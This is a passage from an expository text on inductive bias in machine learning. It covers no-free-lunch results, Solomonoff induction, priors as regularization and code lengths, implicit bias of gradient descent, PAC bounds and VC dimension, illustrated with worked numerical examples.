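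Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only moves the same unsupported averaging up a level, and that Wolpert has given no reason to treat all distributions alike. I think they are right about this, since the claim that all algorithms are equivalent needs a justification as much as the claim that one is better.<br>

A weaker conclusion holds without averaging. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation where it does badly and some other algorithm does well. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) proves several results of this kind for learners that predict an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. Suppose a learner succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes. After its last mistake, its own predictions determine the rest of the sequence, so each sequence it can learn corresponds to a finite opening stretch. There are only countably many finite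 stretches, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but uncountably many endless sequences. Every learner therefore fails on far more sequences than it succeeds on.

### Real problems are not random

The proofs include problems that may never come up in practice. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue that real problems share a great deal of simple structure, so one algorithm can suit many of them. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that produces a given piece of data. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has a very short program. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. The chance that a uniformly random string has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string is at most 1 in 512.

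Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets. A network that predicts labels better than chance allows a shorter encoding of them, though the encoding must also include the network. Even with the network included, the labels of many tabular datasets and of two standard image collections compressed to far less space than random labels would need. This rules out, with very high confidence, that these labels came from a uniform distribution. The researchers also report that neural networks are biased toward simple data, even before training.

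They conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems give no reason to design a special learner for each problem. Suppose a practitioner uses 20,000 held-out examples to choose among 100 million models. They calculate that, with a probability above 99%, the chosen model's error on new data will exceed its held-out error by less than 3.4 percentage points. This assumes that the new data come from the same source as the held-out examples, and it does not guarantee that any of the models is good.

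The evidence is good reason to reject the uniform average as a description of real data, but a learner still needs an assumption. Ebtekar and colleagues agree that real data has simple structure but ask what it is simple relative to, and why. They also object that arguing from past datasets to future ones is itself induction. A practitioner can reasonably accept that induction, as everyone does in daily life, but it cannot show that learning works without assumptions.

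### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald look for a justification of learning algorithms that does not depend on what the world as a whole is like. They distinguish algorithms that take only data from algorithms that also take a *model*, which may be a hypothesis space or a prior. For example, the instruction "pick the hypothesis in the space with the fewest errors on the training data" can't be followed until someone supplies a hypothesis space. The choice of space expresses the user's assumptions, and one can then ask whether the instruction makes good use of that space.

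Picking the hypothesis with the fewest training errors comes with a guarantee that holds whatever the true concept is. With a finite space of |F| hypotheses and n independent examples, the expected error of the chosen hypothesis exceeds that of the best one in the space by at most √(ln|F| / 2n). For the 243 conjunctions and 1,000 examples, this bound is about 5.2 percentage points. A learner that picked the hypothesis with the most training errors would instead approach the worst conjunction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore reject the claim that the two instructions are equally justified, and they make the same case for cross-validation over anti-cross-validation.

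This is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems. If labels are random and there are many possible instances, nearly every hypothesis in a small space is wrong about half the time, so the best hypothesis is hardly better than the worst. The guarantee still holds, but it is useful only when the space contains a good hypothesis, which the algorithm cannot ensure.

Choosing the hypothesis with the fewest errors is arguably itself a bias, since it assumes that the evidence so far is not misleading. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this but attribute the assumption to how the problem is set up, with training and test cases drawn independently from the same source. Given that set-up and a model, their argument successfully defends standard methods, but it does not settle what justifies the model.

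### A universal bias towards short programs

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed using a single prior, one that favours data that short programs can produce, for every prediction problem. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) present this method, *Solomonoff induction*, as evidence that general learning is possible if the environment has some structure, even if nobody specifies which kind. Wolpert replies that the method assumes a particular prior, so its success under that prior does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorems.

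The method predicts a string of 0s and 1s one digit at a time, giving a probability to each possible next digit. Its loss on each digit is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to the digit that came up. The loss is one bit for a fifty-fifty guess and about 0.014 bits if it gave the correct digit a probability of 99%.

Now take a list of predictors and give predictor i a weight wᵢ, with weights that add up to no more than 1. Let νᵢ(x) be the probability that predictor i gives to the whole string x. The *mixture* ξ is the weighted sum

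$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\, \nu_i(x)$$

This sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so ξ(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x). If L is the total loss on the string, taking logarithms gives

$$L(\xi, x) - L(\nu_i, x) = \log_2 \frac{\nu_i(x)}{\xi(x)} \le \log_2 \frac{1}{w_i}$$

The difference on the left is the mixture's *regret*, its extra loss compared with predictor i. If predictor i has a weight of 1/1,024, the regret is at most ten bits in total, however long the string is and whatever produces it.

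Solomonoff induction uses every possible program as a predictor and gives a program of length ℓ a weight of about 2^(−ℓ), so its regret against that program is at most about ℓ bits. If a 100-bit program perfectly predicts a million binary digits, Solomonoff induction loses at most about 100 bits on them, while fifty-fifty guessing loses a million. But the bound guarantees little early on, because even fifty-fifty guessing loses only 80 bits on the first 80 digits.

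The length of a program depends on the programming language. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another through a translator, so switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits. If the translator takes 1,000 bits, the bound for the 100-bit program rises from 100 to 1,100. The extra 1,000 bits hardly matter over a million digits, but they could decide the predictions for the first few hundred. The translator can be any length, and a language could make f₂ shorter to write than f₁. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language, one that gives short codes to whatever the prior makes probable.

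No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, and an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that the same is true of any predictor that does well on every string a program can generate. Given any predictor that a computer can run, a program can generate a string by always choosing a next digit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. Another program can then predict this string perfectly, but the original predictor loses at least one bit on every digit.

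Ebtekar and colleagues defend a version of the method that replaces simplicity with accessibility. Their learner has a computer connected to a store of all the information already available to it, such as files, software and the web. They call this its *information vantage point*. A program counts as short if it is short when it can use the store. For example, the text of *Hamlet* is long, but a learner with internet access can obtain it with a short command. The store also includes any better programming language the learner has access to, so a poor initial choice of language has little effect.

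They prove that another predictor can outperform this version, apart from a fixed constant, only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that is missing from the store. For example, a predictor with tomorrow's share prices in its code would do better, but nobody could write it today. In the modulo-19 example, a simple program can settle on f₁ after seeing only f(4) = 4, but a program that picks out f₂ before seeing all three observations would need equivalent information built in. The theorem shows that, with unlimited computing time, no realistic alternative would do much better, though the predictions may still be inaccurate.

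In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) questions whether the method's preference for short programs matters. The regret bound needs every predictor in the mixture to have positive weight, but it holds whether or not the weights favour simplicity. The same family of priors can also be defined without reference to program length. He also doubts that the method can serve as an ideal for practical learners to approximate. With a suitable choice of language and limits on computation, any computable method counts as an approximation, yet none has the universality that made the ideal attractive. He recommends examining the bias that a real learner inevitably has.

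The vantage point partly answers the objection about language, because it ties the choice to what the learner has. It does not answer the objection about approximation, because the guarantee applies only to Ebtekar and colleagues' ideal learner, not to the practical learners they compare it with. Two practical programs with the same store of information can make different predictions, and the theorem gives no basis for trusting one over the other.

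### Where the first bias comes from

A learner can acquire a bias from experience by noticing which assumptions worked on earlier problems. Methods for doing this can work well, but they need a bias of their own. Ebtekar and colleagues prove this by treating each whole problem as a single observation. Suppose a learner has seen the complete solutions to any number of five-feature problems. Any of the 2^32 labellings could be the solution to the next problem, and each leaves the same number of ways for the series to continue. The earlier solutions therefore give the learner no reason to prefer one labelling unless it assumes that the problems are related.

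Wolpert gives the example of two professors who design search algorithms. Professor Smith's algorithms have usually beaten Professor Jones's, but there are as many possible universes in which that pattern reverses as in which it continues. This is true even if Jones's algorithms only search at random.

Philosophers have tried to make the problem less severe by denying that all induction depends on a single assumption about nature. Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss Elliott Sober's view that each inference needs its own assumption, which may be modest and local. A doctor who generalizes from a blood test, for example, need not assume that the whole universe is uniform. This view avoids Hume's circle, but each local assumption needs support from an earlier inference, which has assumptions too. Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that this chain soon leads outside machine learning, to assumptions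 that no algorithm produced, and so back to Hume's original problem.

Evolution shaped the biases that animals are born with, but selection alone cannot make them generalize. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. Each day brings one number, and only the creatures whose function returns that number survive. The first three days bring 4, 8 and 11. If every function was equally common at the start, one creature in 6,859 survives, and all the survivors give the right answers for those three numbers. On the fourth day, with a new number, only one in 19 of them survives, the same fraction as by chance. The survivors can do better only if some functions were more common than others in the original population. In real evolution they probably were, because molecules form simple mechanisms more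 readily than complicated ones, but selection did not create that initial bias.

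## Inductive bias as a prior: excluded and disfavoured hypotheses

Ebtekar and colleagues point out that natural selection in the creature example works like Bayes' rule. The share of creatures born with each function is the prior, and its share among the survivors is the posterior. Without mutation, a function that no creature has at birth can never appear later, but a rare function can take over the population if it keeps giving the right answers.

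Restriction and preference biases differ in the same way. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a hypothesis that starts at zero, as it does under a restriction, stays there whatever the data. A hypothesis that a preference merely disfavours can recover. The effect is easiest to see when Bayes' rule compares two hypotheses:

$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid d)}{P(h_2 \mid d)} = \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)} \times \frac{P(d \mid h_1)}{P(d \mid h_2)}$$

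Suppose h₂ starts out a million times less probable than h₁, but each new observation is twice as probable under h₂. After twenty observations the two are about equally probable, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. If h₂ had started with probability zero, no number of observations would have raised it.

For a continuous quantity, a value can have prior probability zero without being excluded. A prior over the slope of a line usually gives probability zero to any exact slope, such as 2, but positive probability to every interval around it, so the learner can still converge on 2. The learner has excluded that slope only if some interval around it has probability zero.

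### Three learners in the five-feature world

Three learners can show how much the prior matters. All of them use Bayes' rule and trust the labels. The *uniform learner* gives each of the 2^32 concepts the same prior. The *confined learner* gives each of the 243 conjunctions a prior of 1/243 and every other concept zero. The *mixed learner* spreads half its prior evenly over the conjunctions and the other half evenly over all 2^32 concepts. (The second half includes the conjunctions again, but it gives them too little to affect the figures below.)

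The target is 1????, and the learners receive the same three examples as before: the members 11111 and 10000 and the non-member 01111. The confined learner now assigns probability 1 to 1????, the only conjunction consistent with the examples. The uniform learner still assigns probability 1/2 to each unseen object being a member, and more examples will not change this.

The mixed learner has to weigh its two halves by how probable each made the labels. One conjunction in 243 fits, so the labels had probability 1/243 under the first half. Under the second half, each distinct example had an even chance of either label, so k examples had probability 2^(−k). The equal halves of the prior cancel, and the odds of 1???? against everything else are

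$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac{1}{243}}{\tfrac12 \times 2^{-k}} = \frac{2^k}{243}$$

After three examples the odds are 8 to 243, or about 1 to 30. They are so low because the labels of the two members, 11111 and 10000, counted against conjunctions as a group. Only two of the 243 conjunctions accept both, while a quarter of all concepts do. Every further example that fits 1???? doubles the odds.

| Distinct examples, all fitting 1???? | Odds of 1???? | Probability of 1???? | Probability that an unseen object beginning with 1 is a member |
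|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 to 1 | 3.2% | 51.6% |
| 8 | 1.05 to 1 | 51.3% | 75.7% |
| 12 | 17 to 1 | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| 16 | 270 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.8% |

The mixed learner therefore needs eight examples to reach even odds for a rule that the confined learner accepted after three, but it can still turn to other hypotheses if every conjunction is ruled out. For instance, if the ninth example is 01100, labelled a member, no conjunction fits all nine labels. The confined learner then has no hypotheses left, while the mixed learner moves all its probability to the unrestricted half.

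That half makes no predictions about unseen objects, so the mixed learner has dropped a false rule without finding a better one. It would do better with an intermediate set of hypotheses. For example, it could give a third of its prior to the conjunctions, a third to rules that join two conjunctions with "or", and a third to all concepts. There are fewer than 30,000 "or" rules. If one of them, such as "1???? or ?11??", is true, it has more weight than the unrestricted third after at most 15 distinct examples, because 2^15 is 32,768, which is more than 30,000.

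*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* describes *residual pathway priors*, which make a neural network favour a symmetry without imposing it. On molecules, where rotation doesn't change the answer, a network with this preference did as well as one constrained to have exact rotation symmetry. The network with the preference needed very little data to become almost perfectly symmetric. When the data had only an approximate symmetry, or none, it did much better than the constrained network.

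### Regularization as a prior

The penalties used in regularization can also be read as priors. The standard example is *ridge regression*, which fits a linear function while penalizing large weights. It can be derived from two assumptions that use the *Gaussian* distribution, the bell curve. A Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s gives a value z a probability density proportional to exp(−(z − m)²/(2s²)).

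First, assume that each output yᵢ equals w · xᵢ, the weighted sum of its inputs, plus Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. This gives the likelihood. Second, assume that each weight wⱼ comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. This is the prior. Multiplying them gives

$$P(w \mid d) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) \times \exp\left(-\frac{\sum_j w_j^2}{2\tau^2}\right)$$

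The most probable weights make this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm, reversing the sign and multiplying by 2σ² turns the task into minimizing

$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

Ridge regression minimizes exactly this quantity. The penalty strength λ is high when the data are noisy or the prior is concentrated on small weights.

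Suppose a model has one weight, every input is 1, and the n observed outputs average 4. The best weight is then 4n/(n + λ). With λ = 1, it is 2 after one observation, about 3.6 after ten and 3.96 after a hundred, so the data gradually overcome the preference for small weights. A learner that excluded all weights above 2 would stay at 2 however many observations it received.

*Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) likewise interprets *weight decay*, which penalizes large weights in a neural network, as a Gaussian prior over those weights. Other priors lead to other penalties. If the prior density falls exponentially with a weight's absolute size, the penalty is proportional to the absolute size rather than its square, and many weights tend to be exactly zero in the best solution.

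A prior can also penalise some weights more heavily than others. Griffiths uses such a prior for eighth-degree polynomials, h(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x + … + θ₈x⁸. Each coefficient θₖ has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation αβ^k, where β is less than 1. If β is 0.1, the standard deviation is α/10 for the coefficient of x, α/100 for x² and α/100,000,000 for x⁸. By the derivation above, the penalty on θₖ² is σ²/(α²β^(2k)), so with β at 0.1 it grows 100-fold with each higher power.

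Griffiths took noisy points from a quadratic curve and found the most probable polynomial under three such priors. The result was too curved with β = 0.3 and close to the true function with β = 0.1. With β = 0.01, the prior allowed hardly any slope or curvature and the fit was poor, although the data still produced a noticeably steeper line than the prior favoured. With enough data, a learner with any of these priors could reach any eighth-degree polynomial. Griffiths also notes that a learner that gives all of these polynomials equal probability is far from neutral, because it expects the world to be full of extremely complex functions.

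### Priors as code lengths

A prior can also be described as a code that gives short names to probable hypotheses. Suppose four hypotheses have priors of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. One suitable code names them 0, 10, 110 and 111. No name is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each one ends. In general, a hypothesis with prior P(h) can have a name of log₂(1/P(h)) bits, rounded up to a whole number. Conversely, a name of ℓ bits corresponds to a prior of 2^(−ℓ), and for any code of this kind these priors add up to no more than 1.

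Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule shows that the most probable hypothesis is the one that minimizes

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{P(h)} + \log_2 \frac{1}{P(d \mid h)}$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to name the hypothesis, and the second is the number needed to describe the data once the hypothesis is known. The principle of *minimum description length* is to choose the hypothesis with the smallest total. In ridge regression, the penalty on the weights corresponds to the first term and the squared error to the second.

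The code also explains why the mixed learner needed eight examples. It can describe the labels either by naming a conjunction, which takes log₂ 243 or about 7.9 bits, or by listing them at one bit each. Identifying the method takes one more bit in both cases. The two descriptions are about equally long at eight labels. At 16 labels, naming the conjunction is about 8.1 bits shorter, which gives the odds in the table, since 2^8.1 is roughly 270.

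### Search order and random weights

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues state in *Probabilistic models of cognition* that a Bayesian model expresses a learner's inductive biases through the prior. In his own chapter, Griffiths counts even limits on working memory as part of the prior, because they affect how plausible a learner finds a hypothesis. If this is right, every inductive bias should be equivalent to some prior.

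Search order often acts as a prior. Suppose a learner tests hypotheses from a fixed list and returns the first that fits. Assigning prior probabilities of 1/2 to the first hypothesis, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third and so on leads to the same choices, because the most probable hypothesis that fits is always the earliest one on the list. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that scientists who cannot write down a full prior can still supply a bias by choosing which hypothesis to test next.

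Random search corresponds to a prior too. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) analyses Guess and Check, a procedure that draws hypotheses at random from a prior until one fits all the training examples. The hypothesis it returns is a random draw from the posterior. If two hypotheses fit and one has three times the prior probability of the other, it is three times as likely to be returned.

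Even if Guess and Check draws a neural network's weights uniformly, it draws some functions more often than others. Suppose a network computes a × b × x, where a and b can each be −1, 0 or 1. Of the nine settings, five make the output zero for every x, two give x and two give −x. A uniform prior over settings therefore gives the zero function a probability of 5/9. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that larger networks have a similar bias. If a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the output, so many settings produce a function that needs few units.

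The *parameter-function map* links a network's weights to the function it computes. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) proposed this bias as an explanation of generalization. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured the bias in networks with seven yes-or-no inputs, for which there are 2^128 possible functions. They drew 100 million sets of random weights and recorded which functions came up. Drawing the weights from a wider distribution weakened the bias towards simple functions.

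They estimate that even in the most weakly biased network, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. Yet after training on 64 of the 128 possible inputs, this network made many more errors on simple targets than a strongly biased one, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. Complex functions can therefore be probable as a group even if each is very improbable. The mixed learner had the same difficulty after three examples. It assigned 1???? about 18 million times the probability of any other remaining concept, but the others together had 97% of the probability.

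These results fit the view of inductive bias as a prior, provided the prior is over functions rather than weights. But training can add a further bias. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, compared gradient descent with a random draw from all the weight settings that fit the training images perfectly. Sampling them directly would have taken far too long, so they used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many settings give each level of accuracy on new images.

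With 30 training images of handwritten digits, a typical random setting of their basic network classified 28.5% of new images correctly, compared with 58.7% for gradient descent. With 600, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. Both methods used the same architecture and fitted the same data, so the flat prior over weights cannot explain the difference. The networks were small and every weight was limited to +1 or −1, so the size of the gap may be different in ordinary networks. In their seven-input system, Mingard and colleagues found that gradient descent and random sampling gave very similar results.

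### Assumptions in the likelihood

A learner also makes assumptions about how each hypothesis would produce data, which enter through the likelihood. *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings* (2023) counts these as inductive biases, alongside assumptions about the solution. One of its examples is least-squares regression, which reflects the assumption that the data are a line plus Gaussian noise. In the earlier example with heights of 0, 0 and 3, this assumption puts the best horizontal line at the mean. Assuming that large errors are more common can move the line to the median without changing the prior.

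How someone selects the examples can matter just as much. Suppose the learner has seen two members, 11111 and 10000, which leave only the hypotheses 1???? and ?????, and that these two had equal prior probability. If someone picked the objects without regard to the concept and then labelled them, both hypotheses predict the labels perfectly, so each stays at 1/2. If a teacher instead drew them at random from the concept's members, each object had a probability of 1/16 under 1???? and 1/32 under ?????. Two draws then favour 1???? by four to one and raise its probability to 80%.

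Psychologists call the first case *weak sampling* and the second *strong sampling*. According to Griffiths and colleagues, preschoolers and even infants generalize more narrowly under strong sampling, when the examples come specifically from the category.

One can move this assumption into the prior by redefining a hypothesis as a concept paired with a way of choosing examples. The learner would then have a prior over these pairs, such as "1????, strong sampling". But if a hypothesis is only a rule for labeling objects, the two learners above have the same prior and different inductive biases.

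### What the learner does with its posterior

Two learners with the same prior and likelihood can also use the posterior differently. After three examples, the mixed learner gave an unseen object beginning with 1 a 51.6% chance of being a member, because it averaged over all the remaining concepts. Another learner with the same posterior might use only the most probable concept, 1????, and label the object a member, even though that concept has a probability of only 3.2%. Ridge regression likewise returns only the most probable weights, so its penalty describes how to choose one hypothesis, not everything a Bayesian learner would do with the prior.

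Exact Bayesian inference is often too slow, and a learner that approximates it can acquire further biases. Griffiths suggests putting memory limits into the prior, which works if the limit always removes the same hypotheses. For example, a person who can't remember rules with more than three conditions effectively gives those rules a prior of zero. But a learner that keeps only its ten most probable hypotheses after each example may lose the true one if the early examples are misleading and keep it if they are more typical. A fixed prior can't represent this bias, because it would have to give the same hypothesis zero probability in one case and a positive probability in the other.

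### When the order of the data matters

That learner may also reach different conclusions if it sees the same examples in a different order. Order doesn't affect an exact Bayesian learner that treats the examples as independent given the hypothesis, because it multiplies their likelihoods and the product is the same in any order.

A learner might estimate a quantity by starting at 0 and moving halfway towards each new measurement. If it sees 0 and then 4, its estimate is 2. If it sees 4 and then 0, its estimate is 1. A prior over a constant quantity cannot produce this dependence on order. A Bayesian learner that expected the quantity to drift would also give more weight to recent measurements, but that expectation concerns how the data change over time.

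*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) turns this idea into a test of language models, which can learn a pattern from examples in a prompt without changing their weights. When observations are independent draws from one source, a predictor matches a Bayesian model of such draws if and only if it gives every reordering of a sequence the same probability. It follows that imagining further data should not change a prediction on average, and this is easier to check.

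For example, suppose a learner considers every possible bias of a coin equally probable and sees one head. It gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of being heads. If it imagines the result of that toss and treats it as real, it gives the following toss a 3/4 chance of heads after an imagined head and a 1/2 chance after an imagined tail. Weighted by the chances of imagining each result, the average is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as before.

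Falck and colleagues used simple synthetic data to test whether four older language models (Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) predict as a Bayesian learner would. The models passed when they generated short continuations of the data, but in some settings their predictions drifted over longer ones. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) agrees that pretrained language models generally fail the exact tests, but argues that the total code length of their predictions can remain close to that of a Bayesian learner. A prior may therefore closely approximate such a model's behaviour even though no prior describes it exactly.

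### Choices that no fixed ranking explains

Inductive bias is hardest to interpret as a prior when the learner's preferences among hypotheses depend on the data. Suppose a prize is in box A, B or C. Somebody opens an empty box, and the learner guesses which of the other two has the prize. It guesses A if C was empty, B if A was empty and C if B was empty. If it were simply choosing the box with the higher prior probability, A would have to be more probable than B, B more than C, and C more than A, which is impossible.

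Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, found a related problem in a single artificial neuron. A *ReLU* neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. They trained one by gradient descent, in the limit of very small steps, with all three weights starting at 0. It had to fit these examples:

| Input | Target output |
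|---|---|
| (3, −1, 0) | 16 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 18 |
| (0, γ, γ) | 0 |

The first two examples force the first two weights to be 5 and −1. The third requires only that the weighted sum not be positive, so any third weight up to 1 fits perfectly. The same weights fit for every positive value of γ, but training produced a third weight of about −0.04 when γ was 1, −0.11 when it was 2 and −0.21 when it was 5. A fixed ranking with a single best solution would have given the same weights each time.

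Vardi and Shamir proved more generally that if a fixed function of the weights always gives its best score to the solution that training reaches, it must give the same score to all nonzero weights. No informative prior over the weights can therefore explain the weights that training reaches as the most probable ones that fit. An approximate description is still possible, because the weight vector that training reaches is never more than twice as long as the shortest possible one.

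In larger models, the bias can differ even more from familiar penalties. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, Razin and Cohen (2020) studied networks that fill in the missing entries of a table of numbers. In some cases, gradient descent favoured solutions whose entries grew without limit, whereas a penalty on size would favour small entries. They suggest thinking of these networks instead as favouring tables of low *rank*, meaning that a few rows are enough to build all the others.

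A Bayesian description of the box learner is still possible if we allow any likelihood. For example, the learner could give the three boxes equal priors and believe that the person always opens C when the prize is in A, A when it is in B, and B when it is in C. Its guesses would then be rational. Vardi and Shamir mention an equally easy description of the neuron, in which the ranking depends on the dataset and gives the best score to whatever weights training returned. Descriptions like these can fit any learner after the fact, but they don't predict what it will do with new data. Calling an inductive bias a prior is informative only if we can specify the prior and the likelihood before seeing what the learner chooses.

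## Why fewer hypotheses need fewer examples

If we specify a learner's hypothesis space before it sees any data, we can calculate how many examples it needs. Any wrong hypothesis in the space might fit the examples by luck, so the learner needs fewer examples to rule out all the wrong hypotheses when there are fewer of them.

### A bound for finite hypothesis spaces

Suppose the training examples are drawn independently at random from some source and labeled correctly, and the learner must later classify objects from the same source. The *error* of a hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels an object from this source. Suppose also that the hypothesis space H is finite and contains the target concept, and that the learner returns any hypothesis that fits all m training examples. We want that hypothesis to have an error of at most ε.

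1. A hypothesis with an error above ε labels one random example correctly with a probability below 1 − ε.
2. The examples are independent, so this hypothesis fits all m of them with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. The space contains at most |H| such hypotheses. The probability that at least one of them fits all the examples is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so it is at most |H|e^(−εm).
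4. Let δ be the risk of failure we are willing to accept. Setting |H|e^(−εm) ≤ δ and solving for m gives

$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

With this many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that no hypothesis with an error above ε is left. The learner is then "probably approximately correct", with δ defining "probably" and ε defining "approximately".

Suppose objects have 20 yes-or-no features, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. There are 3^20 conjunctions, or about 3.5 billion. The natural logarithm of that number is 22.0, and ln(1/δ) is 3.0, so 250 examples are enough. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible objects, so the unrestricted space contains 2^1,048,576 concepts. Its size has a natural logarithm of about 727,000, and the formula gives about 7.3 million examples.

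These numbers are sufficient, but the learner may need fewer examples. The second number is about seven times the number of objects that exist. For the five-feature world, the formula gives 85 examples, although three well-chosen ones were enough to identify 1????. The formula gives high numbers because they must be enough for every target in the space, every source of examples and every choice among the hypotheses that fit.

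Comparing the numbers of examples that suffice for each learner therefore doesn't prove that the unrestricted learner needs more, but a separate argument does. Suppose all 1,048,576 objects are equally likely to come up, and the target is chosen at random from all the concepts. Each unseen object is then equally likely to have either label, so any learner gets half of them wrong on average. To bring its expected error down to 10%, a learner must have seen 80% of the objects, about 839,000. If the target is instead a conjunction, the learner restricted to conjunctions needs at most 250 examples.

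### VC dimension

Counting hypotheses doesn't work for an infinite space, such as all the straight lines that could divide points on a page into two groups. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures a space's *capacity*, meaning how many different labelings of data it can fit. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) defines it as the size of the largest set of objects that the space *shatters*. A space shatters a set if, for every possible labeling of the objects, it contains a hypothesis that produces that labeling.

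Straight lines can divide the three corners of a triangle in all eight possible ways. They can't separate two opposite corners of a square from the other two, and every other set of four points also has a labeling that no line produces. The VC dimension of straight lines is therefore 3, even though there are infinitely many of them.

The VC dimension of conjunctions on 20 features is 20. It is at least 20 because conjunctions can separate 20 objects in every possible way when each object has a 0 in a different position and 1s everywhere else. To reject any subset of these objects, a conjunction requires a 1 in each position where a rejected object has its 0. The other objects have 1s in all of those positions, so the conjunction accepts them.

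To see that it is no more than 20, suppose conjunctions could shatter 21 objects. Then for each object, some conjunction rejects it and accepts the other 20, so that conjunction contains a condition that only this object violates. That makes 21 conditions on 20 features, so two of them must concern the same feature. If both require the same value, they are the same condition and two objects violate it, although only one object can violate each condition. If one requires a 1 and the other a 0, each of the remaining 19 objects must satisfy both, which is impossible.

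The space of all concepts shatters the entire set of objects, so its VC dimension is 2^20, or 1,048,576. Sterkenburg presents a theorem that turns this difference into a difference in sample size. For a space with VC dimension d, the number of examples needed lies between two fixed multiples of

$$\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The lower limit applies to every learning method. The formula has ε² because this version of the theorem allows for a space with no perfect hypothesis and requires only that the learner come within ε of the best one available. With δ at 0.05, the expression is about 46,000 times as large for all concepts as for conjunctions. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so the actual ratio may differ.

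The number of adjustable settings is a less reliable guide to capacity. As Sterkenburg notes, the curves sin(αx) have only one setting, α, but their VC dimension is infinite, because any number of points can be placed so that each possible labeling is produced by some curve in the family.

### The content of the hypotheses does not matter

The derivation of the bound used the number of hypotheses but not their content. Suppose we shuffle the 1,048,576 objects, so that each takes another's place, and apply the conjunctions to the shuffled list. The resulting 3.5 billion concepts look like arbitrary collections of objects, but they have the same guarantee as the original conjunctions. If the target is one of them, 250 examples are enough.

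The computer scientist Judea Pearl made this point in 1978, in a passage that Sterkenburg quotes. Pearl had shown that short descriptions lead to better guarantees, but added that the role of simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis". There are few short descriptions, so a hypothesis space that contains only those is small. An equally small space of long descriptions would have given equally good guarantees.

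We therefore can't use the bound to argue that the world is more likely to follow conjunctions than shuffled conjunctions. Any reason to believe that has to come from what we know about the problem. We also have to choose the hypothesis space before seeing the examples. Otherwise we could pick one hypothesis that fits the data and treat it as a space of size one.

A preference bias can save almost as many examples as a restriction. Instead of spreading the accepted risk δ evenly over the hypotheses, we can give each hypothesis h a share δP(h), where P is a prior chosen in advance. The same steps then show that a hypothesis that fits the data is reliable after

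$$m \ge \frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples. Consider a 20-feature version of the mixed learner, which gives half its prior to conjunctions and half to all concepts. If it finds a conjunction that fits, it needs 257 examples to rely on it, only seven more than a learner that considers nothing else. If no conjunction fits, it can still choose another concept, but then the bound returns to about 7.3 million.

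*Structural risk minimization*, which Sterkenburg and colleagues describe, works similarly. It arranges several hypothesis spaces in a sequence and adds a penalty to each hypothesis's training error. The penalty depends on the capacity of the first space in the sequence that contains the hypothesis, so the guarantee is stronger for hypotheses from low-capacity spaces.

### Symmetry as an exact reduction

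Assuming a symmetry shrinks the space of concepts by an amount we can count exactly. There are 16 black-and-white images of two by two pixels, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 concepts. Suppose that turning an image by 90 degrees never changes its label. The images then fall into six *orbits*, which are sets of images that are rotations of one another: all white, one black pixel, two black pixels side by side, two on a diagonal, three black pixels, and all black. A concept that respects the symmetry gives every image in an orbit the same label, so only 2^6 = 64 concepts remain, and the VC dimension falls from 16 to 6.

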